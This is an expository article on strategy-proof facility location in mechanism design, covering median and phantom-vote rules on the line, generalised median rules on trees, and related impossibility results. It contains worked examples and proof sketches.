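# Strategy-proof facility location on lines, trees, circles, graphs and Euclidean spaces

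## The location problem and the properties asked of a rule

Strategy-proof facility location is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. A group has to pick a single location in some space. Each member wants it as near as possible to a favourite spot that only that member knows. Whoever runs the decision has to ask the members for their favourite spots, and the members may lie. Research on the problem looks for procedures that give them no reason to lie.

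Two examples go back to Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, whose model much of the later work uses. In the first, a town wants to build a library somewhere on its road network. Some residents would like it near home, others near work. In the second, a group has to choose the time of a daily meeting, and the possible times form a closed loop, like a clock face. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, point out that somebody whose ideal time is 23:59 should not care whether the meeting starts at 23:57 or at 00:01, since both are two minutes away. On a straight line from 00:00 to 24:00, those two times would be almost a day apart.

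The "location" need not be a place at all. It can be a tax rate, or the temperature of a classroom.

### The model

The problem is defined on a set of locations with a distance d between any two of them. The distance is zero only from a location to itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter. On a road network, d(x, y) is the length of the shortest route from x to y, and both the agents and the library may be anywhere along a road, not only at junctions. In the plane, d is straight-line distance.

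There are n ≥ 2 agents. Agent i has an ideal location pᵢ, its *peak*, and a cost equal to the distance from pᵢ to the chosen location. A *rule* f maps the list of reported peaks to one location. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and nobody can check a report.

The rule cannot use payments. This limits what it can achieve, because a rule that could charge the agents could choose the best location and still get honest answers. Alon and colleagues give the usual reasons for excluding payments, which are often unethical or illegal and are hard to carry out on computer networks.

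A rule is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In symbols, for every list of peaks p, every agent i and every false report q,

d(pᵢ, f(p)) ≤ d(pᵢ, f(q, p₋ᵢ)),

where (q, p₋ᵢ) is the list p with agent i's entry changed to q. The agent's true peak pᵢ stands on both sides, and only the report changes. The condition is demanding, but it buys something: an agent who faces such a rule does not have to guess what the others will do.

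The most obvious rule, averaging the reports, is not strategy-proof. Suppose three agents on a line have peaks 0, 0 and 3. Honest reports give an average of 1, which is 2 away from the third agent's peak. If that agent reports 9 instead, the average is (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3, its peak. With n agents, any agent can move the average to its own peak, whatever the others report, by reporting n times its peak minus the sum of the other reports. If every agent did this, the reports would never settle. The first agent could answer the 9 with −9 to pull the average back to 0, the third could then report 18, and so on. Confining reports to an interval limits this manipulation but does not prevent it. On the interval from 0 to 3, with peaks 0, 0 and 2, the third agent can still move the average from 2/3 to 1 by reporting 3.

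Other rules that aim for a centre have the same weakness. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) shows this for the midpoint between the two outermost reports. If the peaks are 0 and 1, the second agent can report 2 and move the facility to 1, its own peak. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026) describes the general temptation to lie in the direction away from the centre. By contrast, the median of 0, 0 and 3 is 0, and it stays 0 if the agent at 3 reports 9.

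### Onto, unanimous, anonymous, efficient

Strategy-proofness alone is easy to satisfy. A rule that always builds at 5 is strategy-proof because no report has any effect. Researchers therefore require more of a rule, and five further terms recur throughout.

- A rule is *onto* if every location is the outcome for some list of reports. The leftmost report is an onto rule on the line; "always 5" is not.
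- It is *unanimous* if it chooses a whenever all agents report a. The average is unanimous, since the average of 4, 4 and 4 is 4.
- It is *anonymous* if exchanging the agents' names never changes the outcome. The average treats the reports 1, 2, 6 and 6, 1, 2 alike; "take agent 1's report" does not.
- It is *efficient* if no other location is ever better for some agent and worse for none. With peaks 2, 5 and 6, location 1 is inefficient because all three agents prefer 2. Everything from 2 to 6 is efficient, since any move away from such a point takes the facility farther from the agent at 2 or from the agent at 6.
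- A *dictator* is an agent whose peak the rule always chooses, as agent 1 is under "take agent 1's report".

A dictatorship is strategy-proof, onto, unanimous and efficient, but it is not anonymous and gives the other agents no say in the decision. On the line, the rule that selects the leftmost report has all four of these properties and is also anonymous. It is strategy-proof because the leftmost agent already gets its own peak, and any other agent can change the outcome only by moving it further left, away from its own peak.

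Some of these properties imply others. An efficient rule must be unanimous, because when everyone wants a, every other location is worse for all of them. A unanimous rule is also onto. An onto rule need not be unanimous. For example, "the average plus 1" is onto but puts the facility at 5 when everyone asks for 4. However, every strategy-proof rule that is onto is also unanimous. Schummer and Vohra leave the proof to the reader, and Jia (2026) gives it in a few lines in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*.

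A rule that is onto and strategy-proof chooses location a whenever every agent reports a. Because the rule is onto, some list of reports p₁, …, pₙ produces a. If changing only agent 1's report to a moved the outcome to a different location b, an agent 1 whose true peak was a would get b by telling the truth and a by reporting p₁. Strategy-proofness rules out such a profitable lie, so the outcome stays at a. The same argument applies as the remaining agents' reports are changed to a one at a time, so the outcome is still a when everyone reports a.

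The argument needs only that distinct points in the space are a positive distance apart, so it works on lines, on circles and in the plane. This argument is why so many theorems assume only "strategy-proof and onto" and then use unanimity freely.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and why it does not settle the matter

A famous theorem about voting gives reason to expect that no good strategy-proof rule exists. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied elections in which each voter submits a ranking of the candidates. A University of Edinburgh lecture (2026) states their theorem this way: with three or more candidates and an unrestricted domain, meaning that a voter may hold any ranking, a voting rule is strategy-proof and onto if and only if it is dictatorial.

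That assumption fails when residents rank sites by distance. Suppose a straight road has three possible library sites, at kilometres 0, 1 and 2. Of the six ways to rank them, the two that put the middle site last never occur, because no point on the road is closer to both ends than to the middle. The theorem's proof may use any of the six rankings, so the theorem does not apply to this road, and a non-dictatorial rule can be strategy-proof.

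On a circle, three equally spaced points can be ranked in any order. If the points are 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, a peak at 1 o'clock gives the ranking 12, 4, 8, a peak at 11 gives 12, 8, 4, and by symmetry the other four rankings also occur. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here either, because the rule has to choose among all the points of the circle, and some rankings of those points are impossible. For example, nobody who ranks 12 first among 12, 3, 6 and 9 can rank 6 second. A separate theorem shows that every deterministic, onto, strategy-proof rule on a circle is a dictatorship. Alon and colleagues call it analogous to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, with preferences restricted by the network.

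The escape depends on the particular space, not on distance as such. In some spaces, distance does not restrict how agents can rank a chosen set of sites. One such space consists of m sites and one extra point for each possible ranking of them. The site ranked k-th is at distance 1 + k/m from that point, and every other distance between distinct points is 1. All these distances lie between 1 and 2, so the triangle inequality holds, and each ranking is that of an agent whose peak is at the corresponding extra point. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026), which concerns two facilities and a fixed list of sites, uses spaces of this kind. Once every strict ranking can occur, a dictator again decides where a facility goes if the only agents who want it have no use for the other one.

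### Distance preferences and single-peaked preferences

So far we have assumed that an agent's peak determines its entire ranking, with nearer locations better and equally distant ones equally good. These *distance preferences*, also called symmetric single-peaked or quadratic preferences, are a small part of the wider class of *single-peaked preferences*. Single-peakedness requires only that moving along a shortest path towards the peak is always an improvement, so an agent may rank locations on different sides of the peak in either order. For example, someone whose ideal room temperature is 20 degrees might prefer 16 to 21, which distance preferences rule out.

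Every rule that is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences is also strategy-proof for the narrower class of distance preferences, but the narrower class may also admit others. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, worked out exactly which rules are added on an interval. Suppose there is a single agent, a swamp rules out everything strictly between kilometre 2 and kilometre 6, and the rule picks the usable point nearest to the agent's report. If the agent's peak is 3.9, a truthful report gives kilometre 2, which is 1.9 away. Under distance preferences the agent cannot gain by lying, because kilometre 6 is 2.1 away. But an agent with other single-peaked preferences and the same peak may prefer 6 to 2, and can get 6 by reporting 4.1.

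All the extra rules on the interval jump over gaps in this way, so none of them is onto. The two classes of preferences therefore give the same onto rules on the interval, and Schummer and Vohra report that their description of the onto rules on trees also holds for both classes. The choice of class matters more in higher dimensions. Jia stresses that wider classes let two agents with the same peak care differently about, say, the north-south and the east-west error, and proofs can use that variation to separate the coordinates. Agents with distance preferences cannot differ in this way, because the peak determines the whole preference. For the same reason, a rule that uses only peaks loses no information about them.

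### Lotteries, costs and the approximation ratio

A rule may also be *randomised*, meaning that it maps the agents' reports to a lottery over locations. An agent's cost is then its expected distance, which is the average of its distances to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is *strategy-proof in expectation* if no agent can lower its expected distance by misreporting.

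A rule can meet this requirement and still reward a lie in some draws. Take the lottery that Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed for the line, which selects the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4, and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. With peaks 0 and 1, the second agent's expected distance from the facility when it is honest is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2. If it reports 2, as it did against the plain midpoint rule, the possible locations become 0, 2 and 1, and its expected distance is 1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2 again. The lie helps if the midpoint is drawn, which happens half the time, so an agent who could foresee that draw would lie. A stricter requirement, *universal truthfulness*, rules this out by allowing only random draws among deterministic rules that are each strategy-proof.

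Properties such as efficiency either hold or fail, so measuring how good a location is requires a cost for the whole group. Two are standard. The *total distance* is the sum of the agents' distances to the location, and the *greatest distance* is that of the agent farthest away. Alon and colleagues match the first to a library and the second to a fire station. The two costs can be lowest at very different locations. For peaks 0, 0 and 3, the total distance is lowest at 0, where it is 3, while the greatest distance is lowest at 1.5, where it is 1.5. For a lottery, both costs are expected values, and the greatest distance is found for each outcome before averaging. If a fair coin chooses between the peaks 0 and 1, each agent's expected distance is 1/2, but one agent is always 1 away, so the expected greatest distance is 1.

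The *approximation ratio* compares a rule with the best location available to a planner who knows the true peaks. Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, define it through an inequality: a rule is an α-approximation if, for every list of peaks,

cost of the rule's outcome ≤ α · lowest possible cost,

and the ratio is the smallest such α. A ratio of 1 means the rule is always optimal. The inequality avoids dividing by zero when all peaks coincide, and it has a useful by-product. At such a list the lowest cost is 0, so any rule with a finite ratio must pick the common peak. A finite ratio forces unanimity, and "always 5" has an infinite one.

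For total distance, a dictatorship has ratio n − 1 on the line. In the worst case, the dictator is at 1 and the other n − 1 agents are at 0, so the rule gives a total distance of n − 1 when the optimum is 1. The ratio is at most n − 1 in every metric space. Suppose the best location y is at distance s from the dictator, and the other agents' distances to y add up to t. By the triangle inequality, their distances to the dictator add up to at most (n − 1)s + t, which is at most n − 1 times the optimal total distance s + t. Any strategy-proof rule worth designing should have a smaller ratio.

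On the line, choosing the leftmost report satisfies every property listed above, and choosing the median does too while also minimizing total distance. "Leftmost" and "median" have no meaning on a circle, and in the plane both depend on the choice of axes. So we have to ask separately for each space which combinations of these properties a single rule can have, and how close to the best location such a rule can come.

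## The line: medians with fixed votes

The leftmost report and the median belong to one family of strategy-proof rules on the line. A rule in this family takes the median of the agents' reports and a few constants, which the designer adds as extra votes. Every anonymous, onto and strategy-proof rule on the line has this form. A more general formula covers the rules that treat agents unequally.

### The plain median

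Suppose the number of agents is odd. An agent whose peak lies to the left of the median can change the outcome only by reporting a point to the right of the median, which moves the outcome further from the agent's peak. The same argument applies in reverse to an agent on the right, and an agent whose peak is the median already gets its preferred outcome. Groups cannot all gain by misreporting together either. To move the median to the right, at least one agent with a peak at or to the left of the median must report a point to the right of it, and that agent ends up worse off.

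The median is also efficient, because any other location is worse for the agent whose peak is the median. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, show that it minimises total distance. If the facility moves a small step to the right of the median, the (n + 1)/2 agents at or to the left of the median are each a full step further away, and the other (n − 1)/2 are each at most a step closer, so the total rises. The median has an approximation ratio of 1 for total distance, but the greatest distance from any agent to the facility can be twice the lowest possible.

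With an even number of agents, every point between the two middle peaks minimises total distance. Always choosing the left middle peak is strategy-proof, but choosing their midpoint is not, because with two agents the midpoint is the average, which an agent can pull toward its own peak by misreporting.

The economist Duncan Black derived the median from majority voting in 1948. The seminar slides *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) present his argument. A committee with single-peaked preferences compares motions two at a time. The median peak beats any motion to its left because the median member and everyone further right vote for it, and they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to motions on its right. If the committee has an even number of members, the two middle peaks can tie, and a chair has to decide. Black assumed that members vote according to their real preferences, and it followed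 that no member or group could gain by voting otherwise.

### Adding fixed votes

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, looked for all the rules that share these virtues when agents report only their peaks. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives full proofs of the results. A rule that uses only the peaks is strategy-proof and anonymous if and only if there are n + 1 constants b₀, …, bₙ such that

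f(p) = median(p₁, …, pₙ, b₀, …, bₙ).

The constants are the *fixed votes*, which much of the literature calls "phantoms". Some may be at the ends of the line, or at plus or minus infinity if the line has no ends. The median is always unique because 2n + 1 is odd.

Particular choices of the fixed votes give familiar rules. If all n + 1 fixed votes are at 5, the outcome is always 5. If k of them are at the right end and the rest are at the left end, the outcome is the k-th smallest report. Setting k = 1 gives the leftmost report, and k = (n + 1)/2 gives the median report when n is odd.

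The outcome is the smallest fixed vote when every agent reports the left end, and the largest when every agent reports the right end. The rule is therefore onto only if there is at least one fixed vote at each end. Those two votes cancel in the median, leaving n − 1 fixed votes that can affect the outcome. The reports outnumber these remaining votes, so the median always lies within the range of the reports, and the rule is efficient. Onto and efficient are therefore equivalent for anonymous strategy-proof rules on the line.

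Suppose three agents live on a road from kilometre 0 to kilometre 9, with fixed votes at 0, 3, 6 and 9, of which only 3 and 6 affect the median. If the agents' peaks are 1, 2 and 8, the rule takes the median of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 and puts the facility at 3, which is no agent's peak. The agent at 2 would prefer the facility further left, but if it reports 0, the list becomes 0, 1, 3, 6, 8 and the median is still 3. If it reports 5, the facility moves to 5, further from its peak. Given the other two reports, this agent can move the facility only to locations from 3 to 6, and reporting its true peak already gives the nearest of these. The agent at 8 can move the facility only to locations from 2 to 3, and reporting its true peak again gives the nearest one, 3.

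The total distance from 3 is 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, against 7 from the plain median at 2. One reason to accept the extra kilometre is fairness to minorities. With peaks 0, 0 and 9, the plain median puts the facility at 0, at the opposite end of the road from the third agent, while fixed votes at 3 and 6 put it at 3, which is 6 kilometres from that agent. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) studies the general version, the Uniform Phantom rule, which spaces its n − 1 fixed votes evenly along the interval. It is the only strategy-proof rule that guarantees that whenever k of the n agents share a peak, the facility's distance from that peak is at most 1 − k/n times the interval's length.

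Aziz and colleagues prove that when agents on an interval manipulate the average, the equilibrium location is always the Uniform Phantom outcome. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only their own report. For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 9 and the peaks are 1, 2 and 8, the first two agents report 0, the third reports 9, and the average is 3.

### One constant for each coalition

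Without anonymity, the rule needs a constant for every coalition, including the empty one. Write c(S) for the constant of coalition S, N for the set of all agents, and require that c(S) never decreases when S gains members. Schummer and Vohra state the rule for an interval in a form equivalent to

f(p) = max over all S of min{c(S), the smallest report in S}.

For each coalition, the rule takes the smaller of the coalition's constant and its members' leftmost report, then chooses the largest of these numbers. The empty coalition's number is c(∅). Moulin and Weymark describe the same rules using a minimum of maxima instead.

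The constant c(S) is the outcome when every member of S reports the right end and everybody else reports the left end. It also measures the coalition's power, because if all members of S report c(S) or something to its right, the facility cannot end up to the left of c(S), whatever the others do. The rule is onto exactly when c(∅) is the left end and c(N) is the right end. An onto rule therefore has 2ⁿ − 2 constants left to choose, which is six for three agents and 1,022 for ten.

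For three agents on the road from 0 to 9, the six constants of some onto rules are these:

| Rule | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is a dictator | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Leftmost report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed votes at 3 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the dictatorship, only coalitions that contain agent 1 can contribute more than 0. Each contributes at most agent 1's report, and {1} contributes exactly that. Under the median, every pair contributes the smaller of its two reports, and the largest of these is the middle report. A rule is anonymous if its constants depend only on the size of the coalition.

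Many strategy-proof rules are neither anonymous nor dictatorial. Klaus and Protopapas (2020) describe such rules for two agents in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*. On the same road, let c({1}) = 6 and c({2}) = 3. If agent 1's peak is between 3 and 6, the facility goes there, whatever agent 2 reports. If agent 1's peak is at 1, agent 2 can choose any location from 1 to 3, and if it is at 8, agent 2 can choose any location from 6 to 8.

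*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) cites a rule of this kind that the Iranian Consortium, a group of oil companies, adopted in 1954 to set Iran's total annual output. Each company voted for a level, and its vote was weighted by its fixed share of the output. The consortium chose the highest level for which companies with at least 70 per cent of the shares had voted for that level or more. In the formula, c(S) is the right end if S holds at least 70 per cent of the shares and the left end otherwise.

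The example with peaks 1, 2 and 8 illustrated why all these rules are strategy-proof. When the others' reports are fixed, the coalitions without agent i contribute some number a, whatever i reports. The coalitions with i contribute i's report or a cap b, whichever is smaller, and b is at least a because adding i to a coalition never lowers its constant. The outcome is therefore the median of a, b and i's report. Since the others' reports determine both a and b, agent i gets the point between them nearest to its report. No lie can get i a better outcome under distance preferences or any other single-peaked preferences.

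### Why no other onto rule is strategy-proof

Border and Jordan prove the converse for distance preferences, using a property they call *uncompromisingness*. If an agent's peak lies to the right of the outcome, the outcome stays the same when the agent instead reports any other point to its right, or the outcome itself. The same holds on the left. An agent therefore gains nothing by exaggerating their position, or by moderating it without crossing the outcome.

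As one agent's report moves along the line, the outcome of an uncompromising rule stays fixed, then may move with the report for a while, then stays fixed again. Border and Jordan show that an uncompromising rule on the whole line that is differentiable everywhere, and so has no kinks where the outcome starts or stops moving, must be constant or a dictatorship. This rules out smooth compromises such as the average.

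Half of the property follows from strategy-proofness alone. Suppose the outcome is x, and an agent whose report p lies to the right of x changes it to a point q between x and p. Call the new outcome y.

- An agent whose true peak is q could get x by reporting p. So y is at most as far from q as x is, which places y between x and 2q − x.
- An agent whose true peak is p could get y by reporting q. So y is at least as far from p as x is, which places y at or left of x, or at or right of 2p − x.

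Since q is less than p, only y = x satisfies both conditions. So moving a peak towards the outcome without passing it does not change the outcome.

This half already implies that the outcome lies between the outermost peaks. If the outcome lay to the right of every peak, all agents could move their reports towards it, to the rightmost peak, without changing it. The rule would then fail to choose a point that every agent reports, which is impossible because a strategy-proof onto rule is unanimous.

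The other half, which concerns moves away from the outcome, needs unanimity. Suppose that an agent moves its report to the right, away from x, and that the outcome jumps from x to some y as the report passes a point u. Agents with peaks just left and just right of u must not gain by imitating each other, so x and y must be equally far from u, on opposite sides. If no other agent's peak lies at y or beyond, a report just past u puts the facility to the right of every report, which is impossible. If some peaks do lie there, suppose we move them one at a time to a point slightly short of y. While the first agent reports a point to the left of u, these are moves towards x, and the outcome stays at x. When the first agent reports a point just to the right of u, the outcome must stay close to y, because a moved agent could otherwise restore it by lying. But y now lies beyond every report, so the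 outcome must be slightly nearer to u than x is. An agent with a peak just left of u would then gain by reporting a point just right of it, so the jump cannot happen.

On an interval, the max-min formula follows from moving reports to the ends. Let x be the outcome and let S be the set of agents with peaks to the right of x. If everyone in S reports the right end and everyone with a peak to the left of x reports the left end, the outcome is still x by uncompromisingness. If nobody's peak is at x, all reports are now at the ends, so x is the constant c(S) by definition.

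If a group K has its peak at x, we send its members to the left end as well. The outcome cannot move right, because uncompromisingness would then imply that it was already there before the move, so c(S) is at most x. Sending K to the right end instead shows in the same way that c(S ∪ K) is at least x, so S ∪ K contributes exactly x to the formula. Coalitions inside S contribute at most c(S), and any other coalition contains an agent whose peak is at x or to its left, so it contributes at most x. The maximum is therefore x, and the formula agrees with the rule at every list of peaks. Border and Jordan worked on the unbounded line, where limits replace the two ends, and Schummer and Vohra sketch why the result carries over to intervals.

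### Rules that look beyond the peaks

Moulin's assumption that a rule uses only the peaks excludes no rules under distance preferences, but it excludes some under the wider class of single-peaked preferences. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give an example that chooses between the two ends of the interval from 0 to 1. It picks 1 if more agents strictly prefer 1 to 0 than find 0 at least as good as 1, and otherwise picks 0. This rule is strategy-proof and anonymous, but it uses more than the peaks, because two agents who both have their peak at 0.4 may rank 0 and 1 differently.

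Ching (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, replaced Moulin's assumption with continuity, which requires that small changes in the reported preferences change the outcome only slightly. The strategy-proof continuous rules are exactly the medians with 2ⁿ constants, so they still use only peaks. Ching also wrote the unequal rules as medians of the n peaks and n + 1 of the constants, where the order of the peaks determines which constants are used. In the two-agent example with constants 6 and 3, the fixed votes are 0, 6 and 9 when agent 1's peak is further right, and 0, 3 and 9 when agent 2's is.

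For onto rules, continuity is unnecessary as well. Weymark proves that a strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences uses only the peaks if and only if its possible outcomes have no gaps. If there is a gap, agents who share a peak inside it may all prefer its left edge or all prefer its right edge. A strategy-proof rule has to choose the edge they prefer, which the peak alone doesn't determine. An onto rule has no gaps, so Moulin's assumption was redundant for it.

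### Two directions and a single path

The proof relies on two features of the line. First, only one path joins any two points, so "towards the outcome" has a single meaning. Second, every point other than the outcome lies to its left or right, so once all the reports are at the ends, the coalition at the right end determines where every report is. A tree also has a single path between any two points, but it has junctions with three or more directions. A strategy-proof onto rule on a tree consists of a median rule for every path, with conditions that make these rules agree. The plane has infinitely many directions, although for suitable preferences Border and Jordan recover a one-dimensional rule for each coordinate. A circle has two directions but no ends, so a report that keeps moving away from the outcome eventually comes back to it from the other side.

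## Trees: one median rule for every path

A *tree* is a network with exactly one path between any two of its points. For example, a main road with side roads that never rejoin it is a tree. The dead ends are its *leaves*, and the places where three or more roads meet are its junctions. A line segment is the simplest tree, with two leaves and no junctions. The peaks and the facility may again be anywhere along the roads.

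"Left" and "right" have no clear meaning at a junction of a tree, but a point can still lie between two others. For any three points of a tree, the three paths that join them in pairs share exactly one point, called their median. If one of the three points lies on the path between the other two, it is the median. Otherwise, the median is the junction where the paths to the three points separate.

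### The tree median

Any point of a tree divides the rest into branches, one for each direction leading away from it. When the number of agents, n, is odd, a walk from any starting point finds the median of their peaks. The walk moves into whichever branch holds more than half of the peaks, and stops at the first point where no branch does. It never turns back, because the part of the tree behind it holds less than half of the peaks. It also ends at the same point wherever it starts. If there were two stopping points, m and m′, the branch at m towards m′ and the branch at m′ towards m would together cover the whole tree. But each would hold at most (n − 1)/2 of the n peaks, so at least one peak would lie in neither branch, which is impossible.

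Suppose three roads A, B and C, each 9 kilometres long, meet at a junction O, and let A4 be the point on road A that is 4 kilometres from O. Five agents have peaks at A2, A6, B3, B5 and C1. No road holds three of them, so the median is O, which is nobody's peak. If the agent at C1 had its peak at A4 instead, road A would hold a majority. The walk would then go out along A and stop at A2, because only two peaks lie beyond it.

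The median of a tree minimises the total distance to the agents' peaks. Let m be the median and y any other location. The branch at m that contains y holds at most (n − 1)/2 peaks, so at least (n + 1)/2 agents have m on their path to y. Each of these agents is farther from y than from m by exactly d(m, y), and each of the others is closer to y by at most d(m, y). The total distance from y therefore exceeds the total from m by at least d(m, y), so the tree median has an approximation ratio of 1. Filimonov and Meir (2021), in *Strategyproof facility location mechanisms on discrete trees*, call the question of minimising total distance on trees moot for this reason.

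The median is also strategy-proof. An agent could gain only by moving the facility from m into the branch that contains its own peak. The agents outside that branch are a majority whatever this agent reports, so the walk would turn back towards m from any point inside the branch. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either, since anyone who wants the facility in that branch already has a peak there.

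With an even number of agents, the designer can add one fixed vote anywhere on the tree and take the median of the n + 1 points. Each branch at the outcome then holds at most n/2 of the peaks, so the outcome still minimizes total distance to the peaks.

### Majority winners

The count also shows that m beats every other location y in a majority vote, since at least (n + 1)/2 agents prefer m to y. This extends Black's result for committees from the line to trees. Schummer and Vohra credit Pierre Hansen and Jacques-François Thisse with showing in 1981 that such winners exist on trees. The argument does not depend on distances, because an agent whose path to y passes through m prefers m to y under any single-peaked preferences.

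Vannucci (2015), in *Network geometry and the scope of the median voter theorem*, gets the same result from the fact that no group can make all its members better off by misreporting under the median rule. If a majority preferred some point y to the median, its members could all report y, which would make y the median and leave them all better off, so no such majority can exist.

Demange (1982), in *Single-peaked orders on a tree*, pointed out that single-peakedness on a tree guarantees a majority winner but not a transitive majority preference. Suppose there is one agent at the end of each of the three roads. The agent at A9 prefers B9 to C9, the agent at B9 prefers C9 to A9, and the agent at C9 prefers A9 to B9. Single-peakedness allows these preferences because none of the three ends lies on the path between the other two. Majority preference then forms a cycle, since two agents prefer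 A9 to B9, two prefer B9 to C9, and two prefer C9 to A9. The junction O still beats each end by two votes to one.

### What a rule must do on each path

The median is only one of the strategy-proof rules on a tree. Schummer and Vohra found all the onto ones by looking at one path at a time.

As on the line, the outcome must lie between the peaks. If the routes from all the peaks to the outcome shared a final stretch, the agents could move their reports, one at a time, to a single point just short of the outcome without moving the facility. This would violate unanimity, which requires the facility to be at any point that all the agents report.

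So if all peaks lie on the path [x, y] between two leaves x and y, the outcome lies on it too. On such lists of peaks the rule is a strategy-proof and onto rule for a line segment, so by the line theorem it is a generalised median rule with one constant cˣʸ(S) for each coalition S, where x is the left end and y is the right end. Reading the path from the other end swaps the roles of a coalition and its complement, so cˣʸ(S) = cʸˣ(N∖S).

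### The consistency condition

A designer cannot choose the median rule for each path independently. There is only one facility, so two rules must give the same location whenever all the reports lie on both paths. Suppose that three agents use the plain median on the path from A9 to B9, and the report nearest to A9 on the path from A9 to C9. Each rule is strategy-proof on its own path. If agents 1 and 2 report O and agent 3 reports A9, all three reports lie on both paths, because both paths contain road A. The median rule then puts the facility at O, but the other rule puts it at A9.

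Schummer and Vohra's *consistency condition* excludes such pairs. Take two paths, [x, y] and [w, z], and name their ends so that both run through any stretch they share in the same direction. For every coalition S, the points of the shared stretch nearest to cˣʸ(S) and to cʷᶻ(S) must then coincide. In symbols, for every S,

if [x, y] ∩ [w, z] ∩ [x, w] contains at most one point,

then [x, y] ∩ [w, z] ∩ [cˣʸ(S), cʷᶻ(S)] contains at most one point.

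The first line means that the two paths run in the same direction where they overlap, and the second means that the constants do not differ there. In the example, x and w are both A9, so the first line holds. For S = {1, 2}, the median's constant is B9, since two of the three agents are enough to determine the median. The other rule's constant is A9, because agent 3 is still at A9. The path between these constants covers all of road A, so the second line fails.

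Every strategy-proof onto rule must satisfy the condition. If the two nearest points differed, the members of S could report the one farther along the shared stretch and everyone else could report the other. All reports would then lie on both paths, but the two path rules would choose different points for the same reports.

### One point that every path accepts

If the peaks do not all lie on one path, no single path rule can decide. Each path can still be given a version of the reports, by replacing every peak with the nearest point on the path. Write pˣʸ for the list of peaks after this replacement and fˣʸ for the median rule on [x, y]. The rule for the whole tree then chooses the point a for which

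fˣʸ(pˣʸ) = a for every pair of leaves x, y whose path contains a.

Consistency ensures that there is exactly one such point. A search for it can start at the point a₁ chosen by the rule for any path. If the rule for another path through a₁ chooses a different point a₂, the search moves to a₂. The route from a₁ to a₂ must leave the old path at a₁, because otherwise the two rules would choose different points for the same reports on a stretch the paths share. The search therefore never doubles back, and it ends because the tree has finitely many leaves. The point is unique because any two such points would lie on some path between leaves, and the rule for that path chooses only one point.

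This example has three agents on the three roads and uses the constants below. Each entry is the outcome when the coalition reports the second end of the path and the other agents report the first. Schummer and Vohra give an example of this form without numbers.

| Path | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A9 to B9 | A4 | A4 | B2 | A2 | B5 | B5 |
| A9 to C9 | A4 | A4 | C3 | A2 | C6 | C6 |
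| B9 to C9 | B5 | B5 | C3 | B2 | C6 | C6 |

Agent 3 is the strongest. Alone, it can bring the facility 2 kilometres out along A or B, or 3 kilometres along C. With one other agent, it can bring the facility out to A4, B5 or C6, and moving it farther takes all three agents. Agents 1 and 2 cannot bring the facility onto a road without agent 3.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have peaks A6, A3 and B4. These all lie on the path from A9 to B9, so the max-min formula for the line applies, with "larger" meaning farther from A9. Coalition {3} contributes the smaller of its constant B2 and its report B4, which is B2. Every other coalition contains an agent whose report is on road A and contributes at most that report, so the facility goes to B2. The path from B9 to C9 also contains B2, so its rule must give the same outcome. The nearest points to the peaks on that path are O, O and B4. With "larger" now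 meaning farther from B9, coalition {1, 2} contributes its constant B2, and every coalition with agent 3 contributes at most B4, which is nearer to B9. The outcome is again B2.

Now suppose the peaks are at A6, B4 and C5, one on each road. On the path from A9 to B9, agent 3's peak is replaced by O, and the rule chooses O. But O also lies on the path from A9 to C9, where the reports become A6, O and C5. There coalition {3} contributes C3 and no other coalition contributes anything beyond O, so the rule chooses C3. The rule for the path from B9 to C9 also chooses C3. These are the only two paths that contain C3, so the facility goes there, 2 kilometres short of agent 3's peak.

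Agent 3 cannot improve on this. If it reports C9, the constant C3 still holds the facility back. Agent 1, whose peak is at A6, can move the facility by reporting C9 too, because agents 1 and 3 together can bring it to C5. But that is farther from A6.

### Why these are all the rules

Suppose that a strategy-proof onto rule chose z, but that the rule for some path through z chose a different point a. Let b be a point on the path between a and z, just short of z. Let every agent whose route to z passes through a report b instead, and let every other agent report z. All these moves are towards z, so the facility stays there. All the reports now lie on the path, so the path's rule must also choose z. But that rule chose a before the moves, and moving reports from a or beyond it to b can shift the choice no further than b. This is a contradiction, so the rule must choose the point that is also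 chosen by the rule of every path through it.

Schummer and Vohra leave the converse to the reader. Suppose that an agent with peak p gets a by telling the truth and b by lying. Take a path between leaves that contains both a and b, and let q be the point on the path nearest to p. The path's rule chooses a when p is replaced by q, and b after the lie. A generalised median rule always gives an agent the point nearest its peak among those it can obtain by changing its report, so a lies between q and b. The route from p to b therefore passes through a, and the lie moves the facility farther from the agent.

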